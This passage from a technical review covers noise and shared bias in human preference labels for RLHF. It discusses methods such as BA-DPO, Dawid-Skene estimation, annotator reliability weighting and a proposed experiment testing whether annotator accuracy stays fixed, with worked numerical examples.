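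Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, traced a known bias from preference labels to a language model trained on them. They added a signature to the end of each response in a dataset and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. When two responses differed only in the name's racial association, the annotators chose the one with the favoured name about 67% of the time. Training a small language model on these labels with ordinary DPO raised its use of the favoured names from 52% to 99%.

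Training doesn't always amplify the features annotators favor, however. On MultiPref, whose labels come from real annotators, longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting both won about 73% of the relevant comparisons. DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens on average, or by a third, but hardly changed how often it used Markdown. How often annotators favor a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much training will increase it.

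### Modelling the shared bias

A correction for random flips makes a shared bias worse. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the longer one wins 55% of the labels because annotators like length. Correcting for a flip rate of ε = 0.2 raises that share to about 58%, because the correction assumes that errors moved the labels towards an even split, when the shared bias actually moved them away from it.

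Ferrara and colleagues propose bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), which adds a parameter for the bias itself. The developer first declares an attribute, such as being at least 1.5 times as long as the other response. Each annotator then has a number, θ, that is added to the score of any response with that attribute:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + θ × (a(A) − a(B)))

Here a(A) is 1 if response A has the attribute and 0 otherwise. If both responses have it, or neither does, θ has no effect. If only one has it and annotators tend to favour the attribute, the label changes the language model less than usual when that response wins, because bias explains part of the win, and more than usual when it loses.

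We can't tell from the labels how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose two annotators have θ values of 1.5 and 0.5 and the attribute adds nothing to a response's quality. Their choices would look the same if the attribute added 1 point of quality and their θ values were 0.5 and −0.5. The comparisons show that one annotator favours the attribute by 1 point more than the other, but they can't show whether the shared preference is a mistake, even if the same people provide more labels.

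A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it can learn a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, but not how that bias varies between them. Individual differences add noise or partly cancel out, while the shared preference is learned as a feature of a good response. Methods designed for disagreement do little to correct this. Ferrara and colleagues tested one that gives more weight to groups of annotators whom the model fits badly, and it removed only 4% to 18% of the planted biases.

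Someone therefore has to decide the right amount of the attribute. By default, BA-DPO keeps the language model close to its rate before preference training, but the developer can set another target. With the planted biases, it removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. On MultiPref, it removed about half of the added length, but the correct length is unknown, since some long answers win because they are better.

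BA-DPO needs an attribute that software can detect in each response, and it leaves any undeclared bias in place. It doesn't need records of which annotator gave which label. A version with one θ for all annotators worked about as well as one with a separate θ for each, as expected if only the bias they share affects the language model.

Other methods need different information. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which they had added an unwanted feature to the rejected response. Their method needs a list of such features and a language model that can add one without changing anything else. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. This happened because the reward models hadn't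 been favouring those two features more than people did, and training against a bias that a model doesn't have can create the opposite bias.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty to subtract from the score whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. They haven't tested it, and it needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement, even when the language model trains against it.

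A small set of trusted labels can replace the list of suspected biases. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use some human labels to correct a much larger set produced by a language model. The human labels show how far the model's labels are off, but a small sample gives a noisy estimate, so correcting the whole bias may do more harm than good. When the model's labels are plentiful, the best fraction to correct is

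B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias, S measures the noise in the human labels that the model's labels can't explain, and n is the number of human labels used in a training step. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the method should correct 9% of the bias with 10 labels, half of it with 100 and 91% with 1,000. Frankel and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. Using the same approach against a bias that annotators share would require a more trustworthy source, such as experts with time to check the facts.

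Adding more annotators with the same bias does little to correct the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about panels of automated judges, where averaging suppresses errors that differ between judges but leaves the errors they all endorse. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when reviewers check an existing label one after another. Suppose reviewers approve a correct label 70% of the time, and a shared bias makes them approve a certain wrong label 70% of the time too. After 25 reviews, approvals of the wrong label will outnumber rejections by about 10, and a formula that assumes independent reviews with C = 0.7 will give that label a 99.98% probability of being correct.

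JABER allows for both explanations by tracking the probability that the label is correct together with the probability that a bias is at work. If these start at 70% and 30%, the probability that the label is correct settles at about 84%, however many reviews follow. JABER can then request a different kind of evidence, such as a new label, which helps if the bias affects new labels differently from reviews. To calculate these probabilities, Yang and colleagues assume that the designer already knows which features of a response might mislead reviewers, and how strongly.

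## How can reliability be measured and the fixed-rate assumption tested?

A developer who doesn't know C in advance can learn something about it from how often annotators agree, even without knowing any of the correct answers. Accurate annotators tend to agree with one another, while careless ones tend to disagree with everybody.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rate together. Erskine and colleagues call it one of the earliest attempts to do so. It uses expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the probable labels from the current error rates (the expectation step) and re-estimating the error rates from those labels (the maximisation step).

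Suppose that three annotators each compare responses A and B to five prompts.

| Comparison | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Share of votes for A | P(A is correct) after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 3 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | A | B | B | 0.33 | 0.26 |

One round, in a simplified version with a single accuracy per annotator, goes as follows.

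1. The shares of votes serve as starting probabilities.
2. Each annotator's accuracy is the average probability that their labels are correct. For annotator 1 this is (1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1 + 0.33) / 5 = 0.73. Annotators 2 and 3 get 0.80 and 0.67.
3. Bayes' rule turns these accuracies into new probabilities. As in Advise, each label multiplies the odds by accuracy / (1 − accuracy), which is 2.75, 4 and 2 for the three annotators. In comparison 2 the odds for A are 2.75 × 4 / 2 = 5.5, a probability of 0.85. In comparison 5 the odds for B are 4 × 2 / 2.75 = 2.9, a probability of 0.74.

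Both comparisons had a two-to-one vote, but the method now assigns less confidence to the fifth, where the least accurate annotator sided with the majority.

With more rounds, the estimated accuracies move further apart and eventually settle at 0.80, 1.00 and 0.60. The method therefore treats annotator 2 as infallible on the evidence of five labels, because annotator 2 happened to be in the majority every time. EM improves the fit to the labels in every round, but a good fit to so few labels is weak evidence that the estimated accuracies are right.

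The full Dawid–Skene model replaces the single accuracy with a separate error rate for each true answer and also estimates how common each answer is.

A shorter calculation shows why agreement reveals accuracy at all. If two annotators with accuracies C₁ and C₂ make independent errors, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1)

Suppose that annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2C₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so 2C₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The positive root gives the three annotators accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the negative root gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both sets produce the same agreement rates, so we can't distinguish a good group from one that is usually wrong using the labels alone. Starting EM from the majority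 vote hides this problem by assuming that most annotators are right.

### Learning C while the agent plays

Yamagata and colleagues brought EM to Advise in 2021. They compare a teacher with the agent's own policy, which comes from the game's reward and so provides evidence from outside the labels. For one action in one state, the update is

new C = [P(good) × "right" labels + P(bad) × "wrong" labels] / all labels

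where P(good) combines the agent's own probability with the Advise formula at the current C.

Suppose there are two possible moves, and experience gives the first a 0.9 probability of being the best. A teacher has labelled it "right" once and "wrong" four times. The calculation starts at C = 0.5, where labels have no weight, so P(good) stays at 0.9. The new C is then (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) / 5 = 0.26. At that value the "wrong" labels count in the move's favour, so P(good) rises to 0.995 and C falls to 0.20. If experience had given each move a probability of 0.5, C would have stayed at 0.5 in every round.

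The estimates for single actions are rough, so the algorithm averages them over the states the agent visits. It gives more weight to states with many labels and large Q-values, which are treated as a sign of experience. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting works only if the Q-values start near zero. The algorithm gradually reduces the weight of older estimates, which should let the average track changes in the teacher's C.

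In the test with eight simulated teachers, estimating C worked better than fixing it at 0.8. All eight estimates converged on the correct values, and the agent learned nearly as fast as one that knew them from the start. In tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8 once the agent had estimated C.

The method can misjudge the teacher while the agent is inexperienced. If the move in the example were actually bad, the teacher would have been right four times in five, yet the agent would still estimate C at 0.20 and reverse the advice. The game's reward should eventually correct the agent's evaluation of the move, which would also correct its estimate of C.

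Erskine and colleagues' 2025 version keeps a probability distribution for each teacher's C instead of a single estimate. It updates the distributions for C and for the best actions in turn, using an approximation called variational inference. In the experiments, every teacher started with a distribution equivalent to 90 correct labels out of 100. That starting point steadies the estimate when feedback is rare, but it also means the agent takes longer to detect a bad teacher. If the true C is 0.3 and the agent can already tell which labels are right, the estimate is still (90 + 30) / 200 = 0.60 after 100 labels, and 0.35 after 1,000.

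The new version also collects feedback only on the actions whose quality is most uncertain. In a type 1 diabetes simulator, an agent without feedback kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the target range 61% of the time. Feedback on randomly chosen actions raised this to 80%, and feedback on uncertain ones to 89%.

A separate Pac-Man test isolated the effect of estimating C. Agents that estimated it did well whether the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while agents that assumed 0.8 did poorly whenever that was wrong. Assuming 0.8 when it was true gave the best result of all, so estimating C works less well than already knowing it. The teachers were all simulated and had a constant C. With people, asking only about uncertain actions might lower the estimate, since those actions may be hard for the teacher too.

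### Crowds of preference annotators

Reward modelling has no game score to check annotators against, so researchers have to compare them with each other or with the model being trained.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with those of other annotators. It measures how each pair of annotators' labels vary together, then finds the annotator weights that best reproduce the whole pattern (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). This relies on the same relationship between agreement and accuracy as the calculation above. The experiments used simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people judging the movements of simulated robots, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. Agents trained on the weighted votes usually did better than agents trained on majority votes, especially when error rates varied widely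 between annotators. The method assumes that errors are independent and that most of the crowd wants the same behaviour.

With only one label per pair, annotators never overlap. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get round this by comparing each label with the language model's own prediction. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p and the annotator's reliability is η, then the probability that the label is correct is

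w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

For an annotator with η = 0.8, a label to which the model assigns p = 0.9 gets w = 0.97. A label with p = 0.1 gets w = 0.31, so training pushes more towards the opposite choice than towards the recorded one. The annotator's new η is the average w of their labels. This is the combined noise model from reward modelling, with a separate flip rate, 1 − η, for each annotator.

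Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and aren't all 0.5. This condition is hard to meet, because the model is trained on the same labels it is used to assess. An annotator who is right where the model is wrong loses influence, which makes the model's mistake harder to correct. The method still raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of language models, by up to 7 percentage points.

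*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the full Dawid–Skene model to MultiPref, whose 227 annotators could prefer either response or report a tie. The average reliability score was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Each score averages a person's accuracy over three possible true answers, so it is not a value of C. An annotator who always picked the better response but never recognised a tie would score only 0.67.

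Huang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the inferred labels, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about gave 45.2%, so about half of the gain didn't require estimates of reliability. With Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

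They also found gains on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. They treated all the first labels as one person's, all the second labels as another's, and so on, and argue that these stand-ins still capture real differences in how people rated. But gains with made-up annotators also suggest that some of the benefit comes from filtering out ambiguous pairs, regardless of who labelled them.

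### Monitoring by experts and by repetition

A company can also test annotators directly. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to estimate η, the share of pairs that an annotator considers carefully.

In the first, an expert labels some of the same pairs. If careful annotators prefer one response with probability p and the expert does so with probability p′, the two agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(p′ − ½)

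On close pairs, the agreement rate hardly depends on η. If p and p′ are both 0.7, a fall in attention from 100% to 80% lowers the agreement rate only from 58% to 56.4%. Liu and colleagues calculated that telling attentive from inattentive annotators would take roughly 100 to 500 checked pairs per person on three of four public datasets, even under optimistic assumptions. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to check about 10% to 50% of a week's labels.

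Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. They model the agreement between the two labels as

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how unstable a person's answers are even when they pay attention. With δ = 0.1, the same fall in attention lowers self-agreement from 95% to 86%, which is much easier to detect.

The advantage depends on δ being small and known. In the October 2026 retest, people gave the same answer 68% of the time, so η(1 − δ) = 0.36. The annotators could have been fully attentive with δ at 0.64, or attentive to 40% of pairs with δ at 0.1.

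### Anchors outside the labels

Agreement between annotators helps to find random errors, but errors that annotators share can increase it. The earlier group was right on 82.5% of ordinary comparisons but on only 20% of the misleading ones, which made up a fifth of the total. Two such annotators agree 70.5% of the time, so the agreement formula would estimate their accuracy at 0.82, when it is actually 0.70.

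A consistent misunderstanding is just as hard to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable. Each could be perfectly consistent while judging something different from what the developer intended.

Other annotators are not a good standard for one person's preferences either. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted MultiPref annotators' overall choices from their scores on separate criteria, using only comparisons where one response was better on some criterion and worse on none. Predictions from a person's own scores were in the wrong direction in 0.6% of cases, compared with 28.8% for predictions from the other annotators' average scores. A system that measured reliability by agreement with other annotators would count many of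 these differences as errors.

An anchor is a source of evidence about the correct answer that doesn't depend on the annotators under test.

| Anchor | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | Whether an action leads to a good outcome | The agent needs experience first, and the reward may be incomplete |
| Gold items | Accuracy on comparisons with known answers | Often easier than ordinary pairs, and annotators may recognise them |
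| Expert labels | Facts and subtle flaws that others miss | Expensive, and experts also have tastes and make mistakes |
| Checkable tasks | Whether a calculation or program is correct | Can't settle questions of tone or helpfulness |

Every game produces a score, so policy shaping gets its anchor with almost no extra work. Yamagata and colleagues use the score to judge teachers, and REPaIR uses it to judge individual labels. In RLHF, developers have to pay for an anchor, and it usually covers only part of the data. If they take gold items only from easy pairs, the annotator who is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones will appear to have a C of 0.95 on everything.

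### A proposed test of the fixed rate

This section proposes an experiment rather than reporting a published one. The experiment would test whether one fixed C describes preference labels well enough and identify which departures from it matter.

Developers would record who gave each label, when, how long the session had lasted, and which response was on the left. They would randomize the order of all comparisons so that hard pairs were no more common late in a session than early on. Several people would label each pair, and each person would see some pairs again with the sides swapped, both later in the same session and on another day. Gold items would range from obvious to difficult. Developers could make them by taking a correct proof or program and inserting an error that a checker can confirm.

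Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend controlling for the prompt's topic, the version of the model that wrote the responses, and any change to the guidelines, since differences in any of these could be mistaken for a change in the annotators. They also suggest using the share of distressing prompts in an annotator's recent work as a substitute for direct measures of strain.

The analysis would fit five models, each of which adds one feature to the last. In the full model, the log-odds that annotator j labels gold item i correctly after t hours are

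(a_j − b × t) / d_i + s_i

1. **One C.** Everyone has the same a, which is log(C/(1 − C)), the weight of a label in Advise. There is no time effect (b = 0), every d is 1 and every s is 0.
2. **One C per annotator.** Each person has their own a.
3. **Item difficulty.** A larger d brings accuracy closer to 50%. For an annotator with C = 0.8, a d of 2 lowers accuracy to 67%.
4. **Time.** A positive b makes annotators less accurate as the session goes on.
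5. **Shared item effects.** A negative s makes everyone more likely to get the item wrong. With d = 2 and s = −2, the same annotator is right only 21% of the time.

Each item has few labels, so the fitting procedure should keep d near 1 and s near 0 unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Separating d from s also requires annotators of different skill, because difficulty reduces the differences between annotators, while a shared effect shifts everyone's log-odds equally. On ordinary pairs, where a popular answer could be either right or a common mistake, s can't be estimated without an anchor. The models can still be compared on these pairs by how well they predict another annotator's label.

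Three comparisons would then show which features are worth including in the model. One is held-out likelihood, the probability that each model assigns to labels it wasn't fitted to. Suppose that half of the items are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 55%. Over 1,000 labels, a model with a separate accuracy for each group gains about 119 in log-likelihood, on average, over a model with a single C of 0.75. If accuracy instead falls from 0.80 in the first half of a session to 0.70 in the second, modeling the change gains only about 7. Differences in difficulty should therefore be easy to detect this way, and fatigue much harder.

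Another check is calibration. Of the labels or votes that a model gives a 90% probability of being correct, about 90% should be correct on gold items. Unanimous votes are worth checking separately, because shared mistakes cause the most overconfidence there.

Last, developers would test reward-model accuracy by training the same reward model several times with each noise model and evaluating it on checkable pairs that no annotator had labelled. They should measure score gaps as well as rankings, since random flips mostly shrink the gaps. If the richer noise models predicted labels better but didn't improve the reward model, the fixed-rate assumption would be false but adequate for training the reward model.

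### How many gold items?

Because likelihood is a weak test for fatigue, the study needs enough gold items to measure accuracy directly in an early and a late period. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number per period. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

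A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would take about 1,090 per period, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

These figures assume independent labels. If 29 annotators label ten gold items each and the correlation within each annotator's results is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the number of labels needed rises from 290 to about 550. Comparing annotators with themselves reduces this increase, because steady differences in skill cancel out. Each gold item should also appear early for some annotators and late for others, so that errors on a few difficult items aren't mistaken for fatigue.

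Repeated pairs could partly replace gold items because they need no known answers. If errors are random, a fall in C from 0.80 to 0.70 lowers self-agreement from 68% to 58%, and detecting that drop takes about 360 repeated pairs in each period. However, each repeated pair requires two labels, and a tired annotator who adopts a consistent shortcut would appear to improve.

For a single annotator, 580 gold items would be more than half of a week's 1,000 labels. The test is therefore practical for detecting an average change across a workforce, but not for certifying individual annotators.

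### What existing datasets can support

MultiPref comes closest, with four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, annotator identifiers and, as *ResponseRank* notes, a record of how strong each preference was. Researchers can split its 41,844 labels by time, but Pan, Xia and colleagues found only 80 annotators with enough labels for individual analysis. Researchers could use the dataset now to compare a single C with separate values for annotators, and to test whether item difficulty and time improve predictions of a held-out label. They couldn't use it to detect mistakes that most annotators share, because its reference answers are majority votes.

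PRISM contains some exact repeat ratings by the same person, but only of single responses. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or timing information that such checks need. HelpSteer2 has several labels per pair but doesn't identify the annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also has three to five independent annotators per sample, drawn from more than 6,400 people. Annotators were each asked for a short written reason, which could help to separate a factual mistake from a difference in taste but doesn't provide a known answer.

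New data collection could fill these gaps with few extra labels. Even 1,200 gold labels, about twice the minimum for the fatigue test, would add less than 3% to a dataset the size of MultiPref, though writing the items would take additional work.
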